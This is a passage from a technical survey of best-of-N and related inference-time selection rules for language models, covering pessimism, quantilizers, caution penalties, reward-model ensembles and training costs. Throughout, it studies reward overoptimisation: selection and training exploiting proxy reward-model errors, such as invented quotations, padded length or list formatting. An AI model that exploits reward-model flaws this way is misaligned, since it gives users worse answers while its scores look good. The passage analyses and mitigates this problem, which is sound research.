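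change in quality per unit of 1/β = Cov(quality, score)

where the covariance uses the current selection probabilities. Stronger selection helps as long as the higher-scoring answers among those the rule now returns are also better on average.

### A random number of candidates

Khalaf and colleagues propose a variant called Best-of-Poisson, which runs ordinary best-of-N with a random N. For each prompt, the developer draws a number from a Poisson distribution with average μ, adds one so that there is always a candidate, and returns the best of that many answers. Averaging the density N·uᴺ⁻¹ over the possible values of N gives the density of the winner's rank:

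p(u) = (μu + 1) · exp(μ(u − 1))

Best-of-Poisson is almost exactly an exponential tilt by rank, which gives the highest possible win rate for its KL divergence. Khalaf and colleagues calculate that its divergence is at most 0.007 nats above that of the ideal tilt with the same average rank. The improvement over best-of-N is small, because best-of-4 exceeds the ideal by only about 0.02 nats. The more useful difference is that μ can take any positive value, so developers can choose a strength between best-of-1 and best-of-2, for example.

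Best-of-Poisson is just as prone to overoptimisation as best-of-N, because a larger μ concentrates the choice at the top ranks in the same way.

### Tuning the strength with HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues also provide HedgeTune, a procedure for finding the best N, β or μ. It needs a set of answers with both proxy scores and measures of true quality. The quality measures might come from a stronger reward model that takes more compute to run.

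1. Replace each proxy score by its rank, from 0 to 1.
2. Write down how the average true quality of the returned answer changes when the setting increases slightly.
3. Find the setting at which this rate of change is zero.

For best-of-N, with Q(u) for the average quality at rank u, the condition is

∫₀¹ Q(u) · (1 + N·ln u) · uᴺ⁻¹ du = 0

The middle factor is negative below rank e^(−1/N), which is 0.94 for N = 16, and positive above it. Increasing N therefore moves probability from the lower ranks to the higher ones, and the best N is where this shift stops raising quality.

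The third step can go wrong when quality has more than one turning point. It can also select a minimum instead of a maximum, because the rate of change is zero at both. Using the full quality curve from a labelled pool avoids both problems.

In one test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and constructed a true reward that matched the proxy score except among the highest scorers, where it fell as the proxy score rose. When the two differed only on the top 5% of answers, and N was about 50 or more, soft best-of-N with the best β achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N.

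A second test used 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each, small proxy reward models and a larger gold model. When the gold score under best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, well-tuned soft best-of-N reached the peak and avoided the later decline. The best setting was no selection in cases where higher proxy scores went with lower gold scores from the start.

Wang and colleagues use the same kind of calibration to set weights for several scorers at once. They allow negative weights, so calibration can reverse the influence of a scorer that tends to give worse answers higher scores.

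### Inference-time pessimism

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, propose inference-time pessimism, a method whose weights rise linearly with the score instead of exponentially. Smaller values of a setting β make the selection stronger.

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Find the threshold t at which max(0, (r − t)/β) averages 1 over the pool.
3. Use w = max(0, (r − t)/β) as the weight of an answer with score r. Answers below the threshold have a weight of zero.
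4. Draw new answers one at a time and accept each with probability w/M, where M is the weight of an answer with the highest possible score. Return the first accepted answer.
5. If the procedure rejects N answers in a row, return one more draw without selection.

With the five egg answers and β = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. Only the two highest-scoring answers exceed it, by 1.1 and 1.4 points, so the good answer has a 44% chance of being chosen and the wrong paragraph has a 56% chance.

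The acceptance step makes the returned answer follow the intended distribution without requiring a list of every possible answer. An answer with half the maximum weight passes half as often as one with the maximum. To save computation in their experiments, Huang and colleagues used the same N answers to set the threshold and to run the acceptance step.

Pessimism limits how much more likely any answer can become, however large N is. If scores run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, an answer can become at most 11 times as likely. Exponential tilting with the same β can make it up to 22,000 times as likely.

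The reason for using straight-line weights comes from a bound on the reward model's errors. Let ε² be the average squared difference between score and true reward over the base model's answers, and let m(y) be the factor by which selection multiplies an answer's probability. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

average error after selection ≤ √(average of m²) · ε

where the average of m² is taken over the base model's answers. For best-of-N, m is N·uᴺ⁻¹, so the average of m² is N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2. The possible error therefore grows like √N.

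Pessimism maximises the average score minus a penalty proportional to the χ² divergence, which is the average of m² minus 1. The straight-line weights solve this problem exactly. The method is "pessimistic" because the penalty grows with how much the scores of the selected answers might overstate their true reward.

### Picking at random from a top share

Sriraman and Block propose a simpler rule. It draws N candidates and returns one at random from the top 1/M by score, where M is a number chosen in advance. With N = 256 and M = 16, it picks at random from the 16 highest-scoring candidates.

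This rule makes an answer at most 16 times as likely as it is under the base model. The expected number of copies of an answer among 256 draws is 256 times its probability under the base model, and each copy has at most a 1 in 16 chance of being picked. With 4,096 candidates, the rule picks among the best 256, so the limit is still 16. If the base model gives a dangerous instruction once in a million answers, users receive it at most 16 times in a million, compared with up to 256 times under best-of-256 and 4,096 times under best-of-4,096.

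A fault confined to the very highest scores stays rare for the same reason. The invented quotations that fill the top 0.1% of scores appear in 1.6% of returned answers at any large N, whereas best-of-1,000 returns them 63% of the time. The rule offers no protection if the fault affects every answer in the top sixteenth, because it then returns only bad answers.

With N = 16 and M = 16, the rule is best-of-16. Drawing more candidates while keeping M at 16 makes the cut-off sharper. Based on the reward model's scores, the win rate against a fresh draw is 94.1% at N = 16 and 96.7% at N = 256, and it can never exceed 96.9%. This gain of 2.6 points requires 240 extra candidates. If the cut-off score were known, the fixed-threshold procedure described earlier would give the same result in 16 draws on average. The large pool is needed because the cut-off differs between prompts and has to be estimated.

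Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, proposed the same rule about ten years earlier and called it a "quantilizer". A quantilizer ranks the actions in some trusted base distribution by estimated value and picks at random from the top share. Taylor's argument for it is that picking from the top sixteenth causes, on average, at most 16 times as much harm as picking from the whole base distribution, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. This guarantee is useful when harm is very rare under the base model but nearly worthless when it is common. If 5% of the base model's answers are harmful, up to 80% of the returned answers could be.

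### The rules compared on one quality curve

In an earlier example, 40% of answers were correct in the lower half of the ranks, 70% between ranks 0.5 and 0.98, and 30% in the top 2%. The table shows the best result each rule can achieve in that example. Soft best-of-N and pessimism use ranks as scores here, and every rule except best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson samples a very large pool of answers.

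| Rule | Best setting | Correct answers returned |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N = 5 | 65% |
| Soft best-of-N | β = 0.17 | 64% |
| Best-of-Poisson | μ = 5 | 64% |
| Pessimism | β = 0.14 | 67% |
| Random pick from the top share | M = 2 | 68% |

The differences between the rules are small when each uses its best setting, but much larger when selection is too strong. With 256 candidates, best-of-N returns a correct answer 30% of the time, while picking at random among the 16 highest-scoring candidates returns one 57% of the time.

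The top-share rule does best in the table for a general reason. Given the rank of the second-best candidate in a best-of-N pool, the winner is equally likely to have any rank above it. Best-of-N is therefore a top-share rule with a random cut-off. Its accuracy is an average of the accuracies at different cut-offs, so it cannot exceed the accuracy at the best one. The same argument covers any rule that never gives a lower rank more weight than a higher one, since every such rule is a mixture of top-share rules.

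This assumes that the developer knows the quality curve well enough to choose M. The curve also varies across real prompts, and unlike a single M, a rule that uses the scores themselves can adapt to each prompt.

### Is plain best-of-N good enough?

Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can be suboptimal even with the best possible N, while Sriraman and Block prove that it is close to optimal with a well-chosen N. Both results measure how far best-of-N falls short of some better policy π*, a hypothetical distribution of answers that a developer would like to match.

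Huang and colleagues measure the shortfall in average true reward. Their bound depends on how well the base model covers the answers that π* gives. They express this as a coefficient C, the average of π*(y)/π₀(y) over answers drawn from π*. If π* simply picks from the best 1% of the base model's answers, C is 100. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constant factors, they show that

shortfall ≤ C · ln(1/ε²)/N + √N · ε

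The first term falls as N grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer as good as those from π*. The second term rises with N because selection magnifies the reward model's errors, as in the Cauchy-Schwarz calculation.

Ignoring the logarithm, the two terms are equal when N = (C/ε)^(2/3), and each is then C^(1/3)·ε^(2/3). Pessimism with the right β has a shortfall of about √C·ε, and Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee much less. With C = 16 and ε = 0.01, the best N is about 140 and each term is about 0.12, while pessimism has a shortfall of about 0.04 and uses about 400 draws. These numbers are unreliable because the formulas omit constants, but the relative gap between the two methods widens as the reward model improves.

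A better analysis could not remove this gap, because Huang and colleagues construct problems in which best-of-N falls short by roughly ε^(2/3) or more at every N. When N is small, the pool contains too little information for any method to do well, and when N is large, best-of-N selects rare answers that the reward model has overrated. Best-of-N uses N to control both how many answers it searches and how cautiously it chooses among them, whereas pessimism controls the caution separately with β.

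The gap closes when π* never makes any single answer much more likely than the base model does. This is measured by C_max, the largest value of π*(y)/π₀(y), rather than by the average. With N around C_max times a logarithmic factor, best-of-N falls short by about √C_max·ε, again up to a logarithmic factor.

The average and the maximum can be very different. Suppose π* spends 1% of its probability on answers that the base model gives once in a million draws, and otherwise behaves like the base model. The maximum ratio is 10,000, but the average is only about 100. The two are equal when answers are either right or wrong, because the ideal policy picks among the base model's correct answers and makes each more likely by the same factor. If 20% are correct, that factor is five. Best-of-N is therefore near-optimal for such tasks, provided that N is well chosen.

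Sriraman and Block measure the shortfall in win rate against the base model, and the reward model's quality by its pairwise error e, the share of pairs it puts in the wrong order. Leaving out constants again, their bound is

shortfall ≤ N · e · ln(1/e) + (excess of π* above N/ln(1/e))

The excess above a level L is the part of each answer's probability under π* that exceeds L times its probability under the base model, summed over all answers. For a policy that picks from the best 1%, the excess is 50% at L = 50 and zero once L reaches 100. Best-of-N makes any answer at most N times as likely as it is under the base model, so the reward model misorders the winner and a fresh draw at most N times as often as it misorders two ordinary answers. This gives the first term.

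Sriraman and Block also prove that no other method can do better in general by more than the logarithmic factor. The first term still grows with N, so making N too large does harm under this measure as well. The top-share rule replaces N with M in that term and adds an error of only 1/N, so its guarantee never worsens as the pool grows.

Both theorems can be true because a rare, excellent answer affects average reward much more than win rate. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 is worth 1,000 points and all the others are worth between 0 and 1. A random answer from the best 1% beats 99.5% of the base model's answers, so searching further can raise the win rate by at most half a percentage point. But only one in a hundred of those top answers is the excellent one, so their average value is about 10 points, compared with 1,000 for a policy that always finds it. A high average reward can therefore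 require searching far into the upper tail, where a few scoring errors can do a lot of damage, even though searching that far barely improves the win rate.

The two measures of error are also quite different. Rescaling the scores changes the squared error but not the pairwise error. A reward model can also have a small squared error and still misorder many pairs. Suppose 80% of answers have true rewards within 0.01 of one another, and the reward model adds or subtracts 0.02 from each at random. The root-mean-square error ε is only 0.02, but the model misorders a quarter of the pairs within that group, or 16% of all pairs. These mistakes barely affect the average reward, because the misordered answers are almost equally good.

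Win rate and pairwise error suit a chat assistant that people judge by comparing answers, because the reward model also learned from comparisons. Average reward is better when the size of a difference matters, such as when an occasional answer could cause serious harm or save a lot of money. But it requires scores whose differences are meaningful, which comparisons alone may not provide. For tasks with right and wrong answers, the choice of measure makes no difference, and both analyses support best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

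Developers cannot use either bound to choose N. Nobody can measure C for a real language model. With a reward model that misorders 20% of pairs, N·e reaches 1 at N = 5. A win rate cannot fall short by more than 1, so the second bound is uninformative for larger pools. Evaluations often compare answers with those of a fixed stronger model instead of the base model. Sriraman and Block's guarantee then worsens by the largest ratio between the two models' probabilities for any answer, which can be extremely large for long texts.

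Sriraman and Block also show that pessimism can do worse than the top-share rule on win rate by an arbitrarily large factor. This is because pessimism's weights depend on how far apart the scores are, while win rate depends only on their order. They report no experiments. They expect plain best-of-N to remain the usual choice because their own rule also has a setting to tune.

### Direct comparisons

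Huang and colleagues tested pessimism on mathematics and multiple-choice science questions, generating about 20,000 answers to each question and resampling pools from them. The table shows results on GSM8K for two base models and four reward models. Each figure is the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single unselected answer. The pessimism results use the best β for each case, while the best-of-N results always use 8,192 candidates.

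| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini, pessimism | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-8,192 | Mistral-7B, pessimism | Mistral-7B, best-of-8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | +0.9% | −5.6% | +4.2% | −12.1% |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +5.6% | +4.1% | +25.4% | +22.5% |
| Llama-RM (3B) | +12.0% | +12.1% | +57.3% | +58.3% |
| Armo-RM (8B) | +12.4% | +13.1% | +53.2% | +63.7% |

With the weakest reward model, choosing the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers gave worse results than no selection, and pessimism prevented the loss. With Armo-RM and Mistral-7B, best-of-N was clearly better than pessimism. That gap probably reflects the settings tested, because pessimism behaves like best-of-N when β is small enough. The differences with Llama-RM were within the margin of error.

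The comparison gives pessimism an advantage because Huang and colleagues tuned β but not N. They report that best-of-N performs about as well when N is well chosen, as their theory predicts for questions with right and wrong answers. Sriraman and Block interpret the same experiments as mostly favouring tuned best-of-N, which either gave better answers or needed fewer candidates for equally good ones.

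Pessimism's more consistent advantage was that its accuracy hardly ever fell as N grew. With OASST on GSM8K, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell, while that of pessimism with a fixed β rose and then levelled off. A developer who can label answers and tune N therefore has little to gain from pessimism on such tasks. It is more useful when N is large for some other reason and nobody has checked the reward model at that N.

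### Adapting the rule to each prompt

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) argue in *Best-of-Tails* that no single rule suits every prompt. Their method moves between the exponential weights of soft best-of-N and linear weights, depending on how the highest scores are spaced.

1. Draw N candidates and rescale their scores to lie between 0 and 1.
2. Take the K highest scores, with K equal to √N, and calculate how far each is below the maximum of 1.
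3. Take the same gap for the next score down, divide it by each of the K gaps, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The result is called κ.
4. Set α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a typical value of κ.
5. Pick a candidate at random with weight [1 + (α − 1)·r/β]^(1/(α−1)).

The weights are nearly exponential when α is close to 1 and linear when α is 2. Suppose K is 2 and κ₀ is 0.1. If the three highest scores are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, κ is 1.04 and α is 1.91, so the rule is cautious. If the scores are 0.42, 0.41 and 0.40, κ is 0.025 and α is 1.20, so the rule favours high scores more strongly.

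Hsu and colleagues call the first case heavy-tailed, meaning that many answers score close to the maximum. This differs from the usual meaning, in which a few scores or errors are extremely large. They reason that strong selection is needed to find high scores when they are rare, but gains little when they are common and mostly magnifies the reward model's errors.

The rules were tested on mathematics and science questions with three base models and four reward models, for N from 1 to 1,024. Best-of-N and soft best-of-N generally improved at first and then declined. Pessimism avoided the decline but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than pessimism without the later decline. The pattern was the same on AlpacaFarm, where a reward model measured true quality.

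Their formula for pessimism makes the weights proportional to the score and omits Huang and colleagues' threshold. A candidate with half the top score therefore gets half the top weight, however large the pool. If the experiments used the formula as written, this could explain part of the early levelling-off.

κ also comes entirely from proxy scores, which cannot show whether the answers near the maximum are good. Two prompts with identical scores get the same treatment even if the top answers are correct for one and wrong for the other. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is noisy with fewer than about 50 candidates and that scores in several separate clusters can mislead it. The method also adds settings that a developer has to check on labelled answers.

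### Choosing from pairwise preferences

All of these rules assume that each answer has a single score, but a group's preferences may not fit that assumption. A majority can prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce such a cycle.

In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) replace the reward model with a preference model that estimates how often people would prefer one answer to another. Their method, Best-of-Nash, compares every pair of candidates and then picks one at random, with the probabilities set so that no candidate would be preferred to the random pick more than half the time. If three answers beat one another in a cycle by equal margins, each gets a probability of one third. The method clearly improved on the base model on three sets of preference data, and on one of them, a summarisation task, it matched the win rate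 of a fine-tuned model.

For a pool of 64 candidates, Best-of-Nash needs 2,016 comparisons, while best-of-N needs 64 scores. If the preference model favours one candidate over every other, Best-of-Nash always returns it, even if it is a bad answer, just as best-of-N would. It spreads the choice among several candidates only when the preferences conflict.

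## Correcting the scores before choosing

Softer selection rules limit the damage a misleading score can do without changing the score. A developer can instead keep choosing the top-scoring answer but change how answers are scored, either by penalising those that look suspicious or by combining several reward models. This is still best-of-N, so no answer becomes more than N times as likely as under the base model.

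### Penalising unfamiliar answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* proposes a method called caution, which lowers the scores of answers unlike those the base model usually gives. The method reverses an idea from reinforcement learning, in which a system is encouraged to explore by earning extra reward for reaching situations it predicts badly.

1. Generate ordinary answers with the base model. The experiments used up to 5,000 from the training questions of GSM8K, without labels.
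2. Run each answer through the first ten layers of the reward model and record the numbers those layers produce, called features.
3. Train a small second network, the predictor, to produce the same features from the same text.
4. For each new candidate, measure the squared difference between the predictor's output and the real features.
5. Subtract a multiple λ of this error from the reward model's score, and return the candidate with the highest result.

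In symbols, with P for the predictor's output and T for the real features,

corrected score = r̂(x, y) − λ · ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

The predictor learned to match the features only on ordinary answers, so a large error suggests an answer is unfamiliar. In the egg example, suppose λ is 0.5, the wrong paragraph (score 1.9) has an error of 2.0, and the good answer (score 1.6) has an error of 0.4. The corrected scores are 0.9 and 1.4, so the good answer wins.

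A predictor that matches the features more closely can make selection less accurate. In the GSM8K tests, a full-size predictor matched them about twice as closely as a lightweight one, but selection with it was less accurate, probably because it also reproduced the features of unusual answers. The penalty also worked less well when the predictor learned to match a random network instead of the reward model. It never raised peak accuracy, and at best it raised accuracy at N = 512 from 71.2% to 74.9%, while the penalty based on the reward model's features raised it to 81.0%.

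### What caution achieved

The main experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the base model and OASST as the reward model, with N from 1 to 512. The predictor learned only from GSM8K answers, so the harder problems in MATH-500 and the varied reasoning tasks in BigBench-Hard tested it on unfamiliar questions. Each cell shows the highest accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

| Score used for selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
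|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Familiarity penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K the combination did best, but the penalty alone came close. The reported weights also suggest that most of the improvement came from the penalty. In the tests of different weights, λ = 1 meant using the penalty alone, so the experiments seem to have used a weighted average instead of the simple subtraction above. The best setting was λ = 0.8, which gives the penalty four times the weight of the reward model's score after both are rescaled to the same spread. At λ = 0.2, accuracy still fell from 79.5% to 72.5%.

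Part of the gain came from formatting. The prompt required the final answer in a fixed format, and the penalty filtered out answers that didn't follow it. In one example, the answer the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was wrong and lacked the required final line. In another, the penalty moved a correct and properly formatted answer from 976th place to first. Formatting errors may also explain the low accuracies on MATH-500, since even the smaller and older Gemma 2B did better on MATH problems with a single sampled answer. A developer should therefore compare the penalty with a simple format check, which takes almost no compute.

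The BigBench-Hard result is mainly evidence against the reward model. Uninformative scores would have left accuracy flat as N grew, but accuracy fell to 1.7%, so the highest scores went almost entirely to wrong answers. Adding these scores to the penalty halved the final accuracy that the penalty achieved alone. *From Curiosity to Caution* attributes this to the problems being much harder than those in the reward model's training data, with surface signs of quality dominating its scores on them. The right correction in such a case is to stop using the reward model, as it was for the programming tasks where accuracy peaked at N = 1.

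The penalty still helped there. The range of N included 1, so a single unselected answer was correct at most about 17% of the time, and choosing the most familiar answer did better. But familiarity doesn't show that the reasoning is right, because a mistake the base model makes often is also familiar and gets only a small penalty.

The penalty can also cause good answers to be rejected because they are unusual. If a sixth answer to the egg question explained an uncommon but excellent method, it might score 2.2 and have an error of 2.0. Its corrected score would be 1.2, below the ordinary good answer's 1.4. This matters most where users want originality, or where the base model's typical answer is poor. A developer can check which of the best answers in a labelled pool rank lower after the penalty.

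The theory behind caution assumes that this problem doesn't arise. In the proof's simplified setting, true quality depends on a few features that the predictor has learned, and all of the reward model's errors come from other features. As N grows, the quality lost by choosing caution's answer over the best candidate becomes a negligible share of the best candidate's quality, while ordinary best-of-N keeps losing a fixed share. But ordinary best-of-N still improves as N grows in this setting, so the proof doesn't explain the declines in the table.

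### Combining several reward models

An older approach is to train several reward models and combine their scores, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of doing this:

- the mean of the scores
- the minimum of the scores
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores

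Suppose five reward models score the wrong egg paragraph at 5.0, 1.2, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.8, and all score the good answer close to 1.6. One model's large error gives the wrong paragraph the higher mean, 1.8. But the paragraph's minimum score is 0.8, and its variance-penalised score with λ = 0.5 is about 0.5, so both of these rules choose the good answer.

Coste and colleagues trained five small reward models on the same data, differing only in their random seeds, and used a 7-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. In one condition, they reversed 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement among human judges. With up to 12,500 candidates, the ensembles' final gold scores were better than the average for single reward models, by up to about 30% without label noise and up to about 75% with it. With noise, quality still fell at large N when they used the mean of the models' scores,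 but not when they used the minimum or the variance penalty. Four or five models gave most of the benefit.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used comparisons made by people and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five language models with different seeds, then fine-tuned each five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons, but they often gave different answers the top score. When two of the largest reward models scored the same 64 summaries, they ranked the same one first 43% of the time if they shared a pretrained model and 26% of the time if they did not.

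The same experiment measured how much a reward model overrates the summaries it selects. Best-of-64 summaries scored an average of 2.21 points higher than unselected ones on the reward model that selected them, 1.96 points higher on models with the same pretraining, and 1.68 points higher on models with different pretraining. Separate pretraining therefore makes an ensemble better at exposing errors, and it also gave better summaries. A larger reward model scored the best-of-64 summary above an unselected one 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the selection, 87.3% with five that differed only in fine-tuning, and 90.0% with five pretrained separately.

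In these tests, the mean usually did as well as the more cautious rules, or slightly better. This need not conflict with Coste and colleagues' results, which involved much larger pools and deliberately noisy labels. The cautious rules also have a technical problem, because Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point. One reward model's scores for a prompt may all be shifted upwards relative to another's. Such a shift can change which answer has the highest minimum score, but not which has the highest mean. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a training term that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

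### Why shared errors survive

No way of combining scores removes an error that every reward model makes. Eisenstein and colleagues found several such errors when they trained language models against their ensembles. About 8% of the answers in the preference data for a chat assistant contained lists, compared with roughly 50% of the model's answers after training. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and less specific when it was for factual accuracy. Individual reward models in the ensemble produced the same changes. Best-of-N would probably shift these traits less than training did.

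This is probably because all the reward models learned from similar data and extrapolate from it in the same way. Their disagreement is a good sign of uncertainty on close comparisons, but they can agree and still be wrong about answers very different from any in the data.

The value of adding reward models depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. If J models have errors with standard deviation σ and average correlation ρ, the variance of the mean error is

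σ² · ( 1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J )

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this as an effective number of independent models, J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ), where J is the number of reward models and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, five reward models are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 1.98. The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 in this example.

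They also bound how much these errors can harm best-of-N selection. If the tails of the errors are no heavier than a normal distribution's, the chosen answer falls short of the best candidate in the pool by at most 2√(2v·ln N) on average, where v is a variance-like measure of the mean error. Averaging five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 reduces this bound by only 23% compared with a single model, and the bound still grows with N.

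Afrin and Shihab prove that a developer needs outside evidence or further assumptions to detect an error that all the reward models share. If every model scores an answer at 1.9, for example, the developer cannot tell from the scores alone whether it deserves 1.9, or whether it deserves 0.4 and every model overrates it by 1.5 points.

A stronger reward model provides evidence of errors shared by the whole ensemble, but its own random errors look exactly like those shared errors. A developer can estimate the shared error without this distortion by using two outside checks whose errors are independent, such as an exact test and a separate judge.

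### Favouring likely or typical candidates

Regularised best-of-N adds a term that favours answers close to the base model's usual behaviour. The obvious choice is the answer's log-probability:

corrected score = r̂(x, y) + β · ln π₀(y|x)

This works much like lowering the sampling temperature. But the probability of a whole text is a poor guide to whether its content is typical. It tends to fall with length, and "I will" and "I'll" count as different answers.

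*Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024) uses similarity to the other candidates instead. The method converts each candidate into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then adds β times the candidate's average cosine similarity with the whole pool to its reward score. When β is very large, the reward has no effect on the choice and the method picks the most central candidate, much like a majority vote for open-ended text. In the paper's tests, average similarity fell steadily with distance from the centre of the pool (a correlation of −0.85 in one analysis), while log-probability had almost no relation to it (0.08).

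In *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) compared these terms with a simpler one that subtracts β divided by the answer's length, which mainly penalises very short answers. They selected among 128 candidates and used another reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, as the gold standard. The table shows some of the win rates against ordinary best-of-N, where 50% means no difference. The second column gives the rank correlation between the scores used for selection and the gold scores.

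| Reward model and prompts | Correlation with gold | Likelihood | Similarity | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP-Large, harmlessness | 0.09 | 46.9% | 62.2% | 54.8% |
| SHP-XL, harmlessness | 0.14 | 40.4% | 57.1% | 54.2% |
| SHP-Large, AlpacaFarm | 0.29 | 26.4% | 50.2% | 50.3% |
| OASST, AlpacaFarm | 0.39 | 47.7% | 50.6% | 52.0% |
| RM-Mistral-7B, helpfulness | 0.75 | 50.0% | 49.9% | 50.2% |

Similarity helped most where the reward model was weakest and made almost no difference where it was good. In the first row, a randomly chosen candidate beat ordinary best-of-N 52.7% of the time, so almost anything that reduced the reward model's influence would have helped. Similarity did more than reduce that influence, since the most central candidate alone won 57.4% of comparisons and combining similarity with the reward model's score won 62.2%.

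The likelihood term never beat ordinary best-of-N, but the test may not have included a small enough weight. The best weight on the development prompts was always 0.0001, the smallest one tried, which suggests that a smaller weight or none at all would have been better. For one prompt, Jinnai and colleagues found that the likelihood penalty ranged from 627 to 5,870 across 128 answers. Even at a weight of 0.0001, that range changes the score by half a point. When Jinnai and colleagues tried smaller weights, the likelihood term gave only marginal gains.

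The length term did well for such a crude rule and was almost never worse than ordinary best-of-N. It may have done well partly because the gold model favours longer answers, which would raise the scores of any method that avoids short ones.

Ichihara and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for regularising. Maximising a regularised score is equivalent to maximising the worst-case score when an opponent may lower the scores within certain limits. With the similarity term, the opponent's changes to the scores of two answers can differ only as much as the answers do. The proof covers versions that choose at random from an optimal distribution, not the versions in the table, which pick the answer with the top score. Nobody checked whether real reward models' errors stay within those limits. The random version of the likelihood method did much worse than ordinary best-of-N in every test.

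### Cost, data and the errors each method can catch

| Method | Extra computation | Extra data | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | Up to two more network passes per candidate | Unlabelled typical answers | High scores for unfamiliar answers |
| Five reward models | Four more scores per candidate, plus training | None | Errors that only some of the models make |
| Likelihood term | Very little | None | High scores for improbable wording |
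| Similarity term | One embedding per candidate | None | High scores for answers unlike the rest of the pool |

Every method except the plain mean or minimum of an ensemble also has a weight to set. Setting it requires some measure of true quality, but Jinnai and colleagues found that ten prompts were enough to choose a useful β for the similarity term.

Most of the compute for an ensemble goes into training. Fine-tuning several copies of one pretrained model takes fairly little, but separately pretrained models, which are more effective, take far more. The compute for the similarity term is easier to reduce. Jinnai and colleagues list it as growing with the square of N, because the method compares every pair of candidates. With cosine similarity, though, a developer can get the same result by rescaling the embeddings to length one, averaging them, and taking the dot product of each rescaled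 embedding with that average. This takes N dot products, so a pool of 128 needs 128 instead of 8,128 pairwise comparisons.

The similarity term also changes how a developer has to test the method. With caution or an ensemble, each answer has a fixed corrected score, so the developer can re-sort a labelled pool by that score to find the quality at every N, as before. An answer's similarity term depends on which other candidates are in the pool, so the developer has to draw many smaller pools from the labelled answers and recalculate the scores in each.

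These tests should include comparisons with choosing a candidate at random and, for caution and similarity, with choosing by the added term alone, without the reward model. On BigBench-Hard and the harmlessness prompts, these comparisons showed that the reward model was the problem.

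## Selecting at inference or training the model

Best-of-N leaves the base model unchanged and uses extra computation on every request. A developer can instead do the extra computation once, by training the model to give preferred answers on its first attempt. The choice depends on how much computation each approach needs, how far the model has to change, and what happens when the scorer is wrong.

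In reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts, a reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm such as PPO adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which makes the ideal result an exponentially tilted version of the original model.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without a separate reward model. Rearranging the tilting formula gives an answer's score as β·ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which leaves

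P(A preferred to B) = σ( β·ln[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β·ln[π(B)/π₀(B)] )

Developers can therefore train the language model directly on the comparisons, by making the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

Distillation trains a model to reproduce the output of a procedure that works better but needs more compute. That procedure can be sampling from a stronger model or applying best-of-N to the model itself.

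### When training pays for itself

Suppose that generating an answer costs g, scoring it costs s, and training costs a fixed sum F. Best-of-N then costs (N − 1)·g + N·s more per request than a single unscored answer, so training pays for itself after

F / [ (N − 1)·g + N·s ] requests

The table uses assumed costs of 0.2 cents to generate an answer, 0.02 cents to score it, and $50,000 for training, including data, failed runs and evaluation.

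| Selection method | Extra cost per request | Requests to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.7 cents | 7.4 million |
| Best-of-16 | 3.3 cents | 1.5 million |
| Best-of-16 with adaptive stopping, 12 answers on average | 2.4 cents | 2.0 million |
| Best-of-64 | 13.9 cents | 360,000 |

A product with 10,000 requests a day would take five months to recover the cost of training at N = 16. One with a million requests a day would take a day and a half.

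The calculation assumes that the trained model is as good as best-of-N and writes answers of the same length. If training doubled the length of answers, each request would cost another 0.2 cents, and the break-even point against best-of-4 would rise from 7.4 to 10.4 million requests.

F also recurs if the developer's goals change. Ichihara and colleagues point out that best-of-N needs only a new reward model when preferences change, while a trained model needs retraining. A developer who expects to retrain every three months should therefore compare the break-even point with three months of traffic.

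Tuning also adds to F, because each new strength of KL penalty requires another training run. For best-of-N, one labelled pool is enough to measure quality at every N up to the pool size.

### Quality and distance from the base model

Gao and colleagues optimised against the same kind of proxy reward models with best-of-N and with PPO. With d again standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score under reinforcement learning followed

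gain in gold score = d(α − β·ln d)

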